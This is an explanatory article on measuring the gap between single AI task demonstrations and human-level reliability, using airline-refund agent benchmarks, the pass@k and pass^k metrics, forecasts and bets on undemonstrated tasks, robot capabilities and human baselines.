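# Measuring the gap between AI task demonstrations and human-level reliability

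## What is the difference between doing a task once and doing it reliably?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that has completed a task at least once may not complete it as dependably as the people who normally do it. This difference is the gap between AI task demonstrations and human-level reliability. Published test results provide little evidence about reliability, yet decisions about leaving work to a machine depend on it. To predict when AI systems will take over a kind of work, forecasters need to measure both whether the systems can do it at all and how reliably they do it.

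Much of the research concerns agents, which are AI models that use tools and take actions over many steps to complete a task. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that any test of an agent covers the scaffold and the model together. A result may not hold for the same model in a different scaffold.

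### A ladder of evidence

Several teams have tested agents on the same simulated airline, so airline refunds make a convenient example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) built the simulation from a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a rulebook, and a second AI model that plays the customer. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of booking. After that, they may cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight, if they have a business-class ticket, or if they have an economy ticket and travel insurance that covers their reason. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so the agent must check them before it cancels anything. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct end state and whether the agent's messages include any figures the customer needed.

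A demonstration is at least one documented case of an AI system completing a stated task under stated conditions. For example, the agent's makers might publish one conversation in which it handles a refund correctly. This shows that the system can do the task, but readers do not learn how many failed conversations the makers left out. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers a later version of the simulated airline, describes two runs by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In both, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. In one run, the agent looked up the booking and refused, as the rulebook requires. In the other, it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund. If a maker had published only the first run, the report would have been accurate but would have misled most readers.

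A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Because the tasks are fixed, a system's makers can't choose which examples to show. In 2024 the best model that Yao and colleagues tried, OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 35% of the 50 airline tasks. On 20 November 2026 the leading model on OpenRouter's list, GPT-5.1, passed 80%, but the newer tests use a different simulated customer, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The tasks may also be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of the 50 tasks after an earlier audit had found errors in them. According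 to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the rulebook forbids it to cancel.

A pass may also describe only a single attempt. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a refund agent that receives the same request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the ticket qualifies, the airline keeps money it owes in two of the five cases and risks lawsuits from customers who compare their outcomes. The agent's answers can vary because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Even when its operators switch that randomness off, small rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are can change its responses. Agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it again, so success on every repeat is a much stronger finding than one pass.

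Customers word the same request differently. One asks for a flight on "Friday morning" and another on "Friday AM". The airline's software may also start to list dates in a new format, or a search may time out. Rabanser and colleagues reproduced such changes by rewording each request in five ways, altering the format of the data that the tools return, and injecting tool faults with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with the technical faults. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models.

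An agent's success rate also depends on who plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed on the online-shop tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate moved from 67% to 76%. They then had people play the customer on 18 tasks of balanced difficulty. The same agent succeeded 51% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

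Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 airline and shop tasks. They concluded that simulated customers give agents an "easy mode" by cooperating too readily, supplying their details all at once and seldom pushing back when the agent errs. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers understated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Part of the understatement may be a statistical artefact, because when researchers select tasks that an agent failed five times out of five, the agent will tend to do better on any further try. The two studies don't provide a fixed correction for simulated scores.

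Reliability is how dependably a system succeeds at a task across repeated attempts and across the conditions in which people encounter the task. Rabanser and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail and how much harm its failures do.

Before an airline let an AI agent issue refunds unchecked, it would want to know the agent's error rate. Over 1,000 requests, an agent would make about 200 mistakes at 80% success and about one at 99.9%. In the companion essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that unattended, high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering. Their threshold is much lower for tools whose output a person reviews. Engineers in older fields define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job for a set length of time, under set conditions, without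 failing. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that the field has settled none of these for AI agents.

Evidence from unattended use is also scarce because few agents work alone for long. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The public often hears about only a single failure. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Without a count of the chatbot's correct answers, this case can't establish its error rate, and neither could a successful demonstration.

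Human airline staff also misread fare rules, so an agent could match them while still making mistakes, or outperform them and still not be reliable enough to run unattended. Comparing an agent with staff requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks, under stated time, tools and incentives. The two studies that brought real people into τ-bench had them play customers, not staff, so they don't provide this baseline.

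### Measuring success on some attempts and on every attempt

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 to score computer-generated programs, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a better way to estimate it. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with customer service in mind, is the share of tasks that a system solves in every one of k attempts. To estimate either, researchers run each task n times, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and average over tasks:

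$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The bottom of each fraction is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The top is the number of those picks that contain only failures for pass@k, or only successes for pass^k. For the agent that correctly approved three refund requests out of five, the five runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so for this task pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%.

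If a task has a true success rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. Two agents that both average 60% can score very differently on these measures. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% on both pass@5 and pass^5. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time has a pass@5 of about 99% (1 − 0.4^5) and a pass^5 of about 8% (0.6^5).

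| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | about 99% | about 8% |

Any other agent that averages 60% falls between these two, with a pass^5 between 8% and 60%, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks. Actual systems are not at either extreme. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the shop tasks in 2024, and Yao and colleagues put its pass^8 at roughly 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have had a pass^8 of about 2%.

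Pass@k is useful to a user only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, solved 38% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 78% when the researchers used each problem's own tests to pick out a working program, but only 45% when they had to choose one attempt by the model's confidence in its text. A refund desk has no such tests, and it cannot easily take back wrong refunds issued during failed attempts. Pass^k suits such work better, but it is still affected by any fault in the scoring. The agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks at every value of k because it behaves the same way every time.

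### Why forecasters need two quantities

The two agents in the example create different problems for an airline. If an agent always fails the same 40% of tasks, the airline can send those tasks to staff once it knows which they are, and leave the rest to the agent. To improve, this agent must solve tasks it has never solved. If an agent solves every task 60% of the time, it has already shown that it can do them all, but staff must check all of its work because they cannot tell in advance which answers will be wrong. To improve, it must succeed more often at the same tasks. Anthropic describes a similar shift in its own testing, from asking "Can we do this at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?"

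A forecast of when AI will handle a whole job therefore needs the share of tasks that no system has ever demonstrated and, separately, the shortfall in reliability on the tasks that some system has. For a single system on a benchmark, let u be the share of tasks it has never solved and r its average success rate on the others. The headline score is then

$$\text{score} = (1 - u) \times r$$

A score of 60% can come from u = 40% and r = 100%, from u = 25% and r = 80%, or from u = 0 and r = 60%. The score can even rise while reliability falls. Suppose the airline replaces an agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 with one that solves each of the 100 tasks 65% of the time. The score rises by five points, but the number of tasks the airline could leave unattended drops from 60 to none.

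Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from that point. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that accuracy rose much faster than their combined measure of reliability. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold on each, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Still, it shows that forecasters cannot infer the trend in reliability from the trend in accuracy.

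Readers can seldom separate a published score into the two factors in the formula above. Most benchmarks report the product, pass@1, which is the average success rate on a single attempt, but not the factors themselves. According to Arachne Mag, a widely used capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, so it tracks peak performance more than typical performance.

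Even the share of tasks that remain undemonstrated depends on how many attempts people have made. A system with a 1% chance of success on a task has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a task can become demonstrated through extra attempts alone, with no change in the system. Some undemonstrated tasks may also be impossible as written. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken.

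## How many tasks still have no working AI demonstration?

Researchers have no agreed count of the tasks that no AI system has completed. Counting them requires a list of tasks, a rule for separating one task from the next, and a limit on the help and money the system may use. Researchers have made different choices on all three, and these choices can change the answer from nearly every task to almost none.

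### Why the count depends on who is counting

The best-known list of paid work is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Most measures of how exposed jobs are to AI start from it, as *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) points out, and they treat every job within an occupation as the same bundle of tasks. These measures estimate what AI could technically automate, as the research brief *Workers exposure to AI* explains, and do not count demonstrations. An estimate that AI could do a task is weaker evidence than a documented case of AI doing it. There appears to be no published count of the O*NET tasks that lack such a case.

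O*NET also leaves out unpaid work. The early 2025 essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the example of planning a child's summer, which involves learning what the child likes, matching camps to ages and dates, fitting in with friends and relatives, and deciding when to chase a parent who hasn't replied. The essay argues that AI researchers test what is easy to measure and that none of them has described what people actually do. It opens with a quip that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend in Boston. A proof produced with AI came in November 2026.

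Other task lists come from surveys of AI researchers, bets and forecasts, and freelance work, such as the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index. None is a random sample of the tasks people do.

The count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robots for Epoch AI, includes the task of connecting the cables in a desktop computer. The robot must attach at least three: a data cable and a power cable inside the case, and an external cable such as HDMI or USB. The computer must then start. No robot had attempted this as of February 2026, so a list with one entry for the whole job would count one undemonstrated task.

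Suppose the list has an entry for each cable instead. A robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, so the external cable counts as done and two of the three tasks remain. If the entry is just "plug in a connector on a flexible cable", no tasks remain, because the battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots do this on battery packs with 99% reliability. The robots' abilities are the same in all three counts. As the entries get smaller, they leave out the hard part, which is working in a cramped case where the robot can barely see.

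AI researchers' forecasts seem to depend on how a question divides up work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, respondents expected machines to beat people at every task about 70 years before every occupation could be automated. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference, and the two questions also had different preambles.

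The help a system receives matters just as much. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, tried to get a robot to use an air fryer. The robot succeeded 5% of the time at first and 95% of the time after staff spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

Limits on cost vary even more. Grace and colleagues call a task "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wants to. Marcus and Brundage's bet on ten tasks allows about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, allows roughly what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. She thinks AI agents might be able to organise a child's birthday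 party, but only with more set-up and expense than anyone would want. Such a party would count as feasible under the terms of the bet but might not under hers.

Many of the tasks that people describe as beyond AI are ones it does unreliably. Anand asked 166 people to name something they had not asked AI to do in the past week because it couldn't. The most common kind of answer, at 37%, was a task that AI attempts but gets wrong too often, such as finding the exact source of a fact. Another 27% named tasks for which the AI lacked access to the right tools or data, and 12% named tasks that require a person to be present, such as a difficult conversation with a colleague.

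### The tasks in the survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Thirty-two tasks came from earlier rounds of the survey, and seven were new. The team kept old tasks even when AI might already have been able to do them, so the list was not meant to contain only undemonstrated tasks.

Many of the descriptions set a human standard. The laundry task, for instance, requires a machine to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Others add a restriction, such as the Go task, which requires AI to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. Grace and colleagues say that DeepMind's AlphaGo probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol has probably played 50,000 in his life. The seven new tasks mostly require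 AI to work from a short description "without more input from humans".

In February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 older tasks. The table groups all 39 tasks by type.

| Kind of task | Met by February 2023 | Not met by then | Added in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge | Transcribe speech; answer simple factual, open-ended and unsettled questions | Translate a newly discovered language; learn a language from subtitled films; translate like a fluent amateur; do telephone banking; read aloud like a voice actor; write a high-grade school history essay | None |
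| Images | Sort unfamiliar objects into classes; make a video of a scene from a new angle | Recognise an object after seeing it once | None |
| Games | Win at the World Series of Poker; explain a game-playing machine's moves | Beat the best at Go with equal practice; beat the best at StarCraft 2 from screen video; learn any new game in ten minutes; beat the best at Angry Birds; beat professional testers at every Atari game; beat novices at half of them after 20 minutes | None |
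| Code, mathematics and science | Learn to sort long lists; write simple Python programs | Prove publishable theorems; match the best in the Putnam contest; work out the physical laws of a virtual world | Solve a long-standing mathematical problem; fine-tune a language model; find and patch a security flaw; run and write up a machine-learning study; replicate one; build a payment website |
| Creative work | None | Write a Top 40 song; imitate a named artist's songs; write a bestseller | None |
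| Physical work | None | Fold laundry; win a 5 km race with a two-legged robot; build any LEGO set | Wire a new house |

The total of ten is uncertain, and Rethink Priorities gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. Some verdicts depended on how the scorer read a phrase. The StarCraft task requires a win rate of at least 50% against "the best human" players. An AI system had beaten many professionals, but it beat the player Serral only when he played under heavy restrictions, so the scorer changed the verdict from met to unmet. The Python task gives the system "only" a specification and some examples. One critic objected that the models had seen such programs in training, and the scorer replied that "only" limited what the request could contain, not the training data. Some evidence was thin. The scorer counted the task of explaining game moves as met partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves well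 in a game of Scrabble.

As of December 2026, many of these verdicts are out of date, most clearly in mathematics. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis essentially meets the task of solving a long-standing problem, since Grace and colleagues give the Millennium Prize problems as examples. A strict judge would still ask how much people contributed. In July, several AI systems earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. After that result, matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, should probably no longer count as out of reach. The theorem-proving task is harder to settle because AI must also choose the theorems, and do so routinely.

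Coding agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it is reasonable to count the payment website, the fine-tuned model and the patched security flaw as done. Two of the language verdicts are also outdated, because they concern models that are now almost four years old. Rethink Priorities judged that AI failed the history essay partly because a teacher had marked two ChatGPT essays at 9 out of 20 or lower, and that it failed amateur-level translation partly based on the opinions of three bilingual friends.

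Adding these seven tasks to the original ten gives at least 17 of the 39. Some of the other 22 need a fresh test against the exact wording. Several are games made hard by a handicap, such as Go with 50,000 practice games. A lab would gain little from attempting that, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that AI can't do it. The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence for the physical tasks, because companies have strong reasons to attempt them.

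### Ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published a list of ten tasks that she was fairly sure AI could not yet do. She gave five about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. She reviewed the list as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Task | Chance given in January | Position in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
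| Match a top player's win rate in the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not done, but close |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the weakest on sale | 80% | Probably done |
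| Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that rivals acclaimed ones | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal | 20% | Disputed |

Both clear successes were well documented. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over months. In June a newer Anthropic model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thinks is close to what a ten-year-old would need. The perfect Olympiad scores included full marks on the hardest problem. A year earlier, AI systems reached gold-medal standard, but all of them failed the last question.

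Agents in one project won six of ten runs of the card-based video game Slay the Spire 2 at the lowest difficulty, but none of 21 runs two difficulty levels higher. They used a scaffold built for the game, which Cotra's rules forbid. An agent with only a general scaffold would presumably do worse.

Event planning shows the widest gap between the subtasks agents can do and the complete task. Agents can write invitations, keep a guest list and order a cake. Cotra says every component of a birthday party seems to be available, but she found no case of an agent organising one. She is more confident that no agent has organised a wedding, because people would pay for the service and she expects she would have heard of the first success. The closest experiments in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* are a group of agents that organise live events and a real café and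 shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Cotra had two AI models do much of the checking, which was risky. For the four-minute video, Fable at first reported that AI had met the forecast, and several start-ups do advertise such videos. But when Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Sellers also advertise the visual novels as almost entirely AI-made, but Cotra suspects that most needed more human work than a single paragraph of instructions.

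People disagree about the mathematics paper. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could check, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She counts the forecast as met "in spirit". The clearest change since August has also been on this task. The Riemann proof leaves no reasonable doubt that the mathematics is good enough for a top journal, so the dispute is now only about the writing.

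If only documented cases that meet a task's full wording count, eight of the ten tasks still had no demonstration in August. Accepting the party, the visual novel and the paper as well reduces that number to five. Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. A list with more loosely defined work would probably include more tasks without a demonstration.

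### A bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, made their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both men accept will judge the result. The panel may count a task as passed even if no one has tried it, as long as the panel thinks AI could do it within the cost limit.

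Four tasks are things that ordinary adults can do, two require expert skill, and four are at the limit of what the best people achieve:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without citing cases that don't exist; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
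- **The best people:** write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Many of these descriptions require reliability as well as ability. A single good legal brief would count as a demonstration under the definition used so far, but Marcus and Brundage want briefs that never contain an invented case. The proof-conversion task has the clearest threshold, since a later amendment requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). It would need a success rate of almost 97% per paper to have an even chance of passing.

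Around the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". That leaves between six and ten undone, a wide range because the task descriptions give the judges so much discretion. Marcus is also a party to the bet, and he made his count before more recent results in mathematics, which bear directly on proof conversion and arguably on scientific discovery.

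Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. They did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Even eight successes out of ten would therefore not show whether AI can do manual work.

### Scales of ability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development avoids the problem of the task list by grading abilities. Its AI Capability Indicators are nine scales from 1 to 5, with level 5 close to full human ability. Each level has a description and some typical tasks. On the manipulation scale, a level 2 robot can put toy blocks in a box, a level 3 robot can set a table, a level 4 robot can unload a dishwasher, and a level 5 robot can help a person dress.

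The OECD placed the best AI systems at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence (the ability to act independently in the physical world). It rated them between levels 2 and 3 for metacognition, the ability to judge their own reasoning. It gave no single rating for problem solving. Language models could take in problems worded in everyday language, which is level 3, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. The typical leading system did not reach level 4 on any of the nine scales.

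The OECD (2025) finalized these ratings in November 2024, so they describe systems from the time of GPT-4o. The problem-solving rating, at least, is out of date given this year's AI results in mathematics. The robot ratings may have held up better, but they were based on little evidence to begin with. The OECD found only 11 suitable benchmark tasks for manipulation and no benchmark that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively.

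A 2026 working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares the ratings with what each occupation demands and calculates a "capability gap". A low number means AI is close to the required abilities. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the gap is 2.0 for production work, 2.5 for preparing and serving food, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services.

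The index is more useful for ranking occupations by the abilities they require than for finding out which of their tasks AI has already done. Food work has one of the smaller gaps, yet Rivière and Denain found that no robot had attempted a complete recipe for something as simple as pasta or salad. A worker may need only modest levels of each ability but still have to combine them in ways that no machine has managed. Legal work has one of the largest gaps, although language models draft legal documents every day.

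### What robots have done

Most factory robots follow fixed scripts or a human operator. Rivière and Denain excluded these and looked for robots that perceive, decide and act on their own. Robots that mainly navigate, such as those that deliver food or carry goods through warehouses, are already in commercial use. Rivière and Denain also assessed 11 tasks that involve handling objects.

| Task | Best evidence in February 2026 |
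|---|---|
| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | In commercial use, with over 99% reliability according to roboticists |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | 95% accuracy in a one-hour demonstration, about four times slower than a worker |
| Fold laundry | Reasonable reliability, including in new homes |
| Tidy a room | Reasonable reliability, including in new homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Unreliable on some steps |
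| Water plants | Unreliable on some steps |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Works on particular objects; no success shown with new ones |
| Connect cables inside a computer | No attempt at the whole task |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Cook a meal | Single steps, such as grilling meat; no complete recipe |
| Take out the rubbish | No robot has closed a bag and carried it out from start to finish |

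The robots at the top of the table work in places that their owners can arrange around them. Amazon's Vulcan picks goods as varied as books and bags of sweets, but it works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Homes aren't arranged for robots, and their owners keep buying new pans and moving the furniture. Rivière and Denain regard the ability to cope with new objects and places as the main bottleneck, and they warn readers not to assume a robot has it unless a demonstration specifically tests it.

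*X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark from September, compared four robot-control models on tabletop tasks in conditions similar to their training and in altered ones. All four did worse in the altered conditions, and one of them, wall-oss-preview, fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. Robots also often complete part of a task. Another model, DreamZero, completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in familiar conditions but earned about 34 points out of 100 for progress, which helps explain how a company can film an impressive step of a job that its robot can't finish.

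The September paper *WLA³* (2026) reports a much higher figure from physical robots. Its model succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on six tasks when the researchers changed the position of objects, the lighting or the background. A well-known rival, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in about 66%. Both models had already trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks, so the test covers new conditions, not new tasks. The number of possible conditions is also far larger than anyone can test. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera angle, the wording of the instruction, the starting position and table height among them. It reports over 700 physical trials on each of three tasks, run to check a method for choosing the most informative conditions to test.

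Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower and more widely publicized figure, a 12% success rate for robots on household tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces this to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, where the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full. On RLBench, which has shorter and tidier tasks, the best method reached 89.4%. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so the 12% does not measure how robots perform in people's homes. Still, the contrast between the two scores supports Rivière and Denain's view that robots fail at long jobs in varied surroundings.

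Robots working in businesses provide a third kind of figure. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's ran without human control 92% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many items the robot folded properly. One customer that Physical Intelligence quotes employs a remote team to step in when its robots get stuck.

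The most important development since the February review is a model that can do some tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reports that the model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the success rate for T-shirts as 80%, which the company says matches experienced human operators controlling that robot remotely for the first time. This human baseline is lenient, because a person folding by hand would do far better than one steering an unfamiliar machine.

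In February, at least four of the 11 handling tasks had no demonstration from start to finish: cabling a computer, assembling furniture, cooking a full recipe and taking out the rubbish. Wiring a house, a task from the survey list, probably had none either. Rivière and Denain describe construction robots that each do a single step, such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying, but mention none that installs wiring. New demonstrations since April may have covered one or two of these tasks. Many robots have been shown folding laundry, but they still don't meet the survey's wording, because robots typically take three to ten times as long as people on manual tasks.

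### What the numbers can support

Each list gives a fraction that holds for that list, on its date and under its own rules.

| List | Date | Tasks without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey tasks | December 2026 | At most 22 of 39 |
| Cotra's forecasts | August 2026 | 5 to 8 of 10 |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | End of 2025 | 6 to 10 of 10, by Marcus's count |
| Rivière and Denain's handling tasks | February 2026 | At least 4 of 11 |

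Averaging these fractions would not give an estimate for work as a whole. Cotra chose only tasks that AI could not do in January. Marcus and Brundage included four tasks that very few people can do. Rivière and Denain chose only tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to assess, which leaves out manual work that nobody has tried to automate.

An estimate for all paid work would need a random sample of tasks. If researchers drew 400 tasks from O*NET and looked for a documented success at each, they could estimate the share with no demonstration to within about five percentage points. They would first have to decide how much help and what budget to allow the AI, and whether a task that fills half a worker's day should count the same as one that comes up twice a year. They would also need to make their own attempts, because they couldn't tell from published cases alone whether AI can't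 do a task or nobody has tried it.

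## What is human-level reliability, and when is it needed?

An AI system has human-level reliability at a task if it succeeds as dependably as people do, but the standard depends on which people. Suppose an average airline clerk mishandles 4% of refund requests, a fare specialist 2.5%, and the best clerk in the office 1.5%. Suppose a supervisor also reviews the average clerk's decisions and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, so that customers receive wrong decisions on only 1% of requests. An AI agent that gets 2% wrong is more reliable than the average clerk working alone and the specialist, but less reliable than the best clerk or the average clerk with a supervisor. An airline that already employs the supervisor should compare the agent with the clerk and supervisor together.

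### Experts, newcomers and people who know the job

Familiarity with a particular workplace can matter more than general skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a handful of real problems from the software of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Skilled outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these problems as the staff who maintained the software. A maintainer fixed one missing-file error in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and AI models failed at it in all 30 attempts.

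The models performed on these problems roughly as Kwa and colleagues would have predicted from the contractors' times, and worse than the maintainers' times would have suggested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, therefore recommends thinking of a "two-hour task" as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An AI system that matches METR's testers may still be far behind an employee who knows the code.

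### People fail more often on long tasks

METR's testers also failed often, especially on longer tasks. On tasks that take less than about 30 seconds, they succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. That figure is slightly inflated, because Kwa and colleagues dropped any short task that more than one tester failed. On the longer tasks, which mostly take between a minute and a day, they succeeded in 286 attempts. The paper's main text counts 558 attempts at these tasks and its appendix about 460, so the success rate was between 51% and 62%. On many of the longest tasks, it was below 50%.

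Models' success also falls with task length, and it seems to fall faster than people's. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve in which a lower "shape" number means success falls more gradually on long tasks. He estimated about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this implies that if a person and a model both succeed half the time at the same task length, the person would do better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones.

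Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't establish that people get better at avoiding or correcting mistakes as they work. The same curve can arise if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, even if the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant or rises during each task. Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in METR's data.

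### How human baselines go wrong

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and those that do often leave out the details needed to interpret it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that read images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for agents and found that only GAIA, a test for AI assistants, clearly reported how long people took at each level of difficulty.

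Wei and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that human baselines need more rigour and fuller reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that reports give the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the AI system's. If there is no baseline, the report should explain why.

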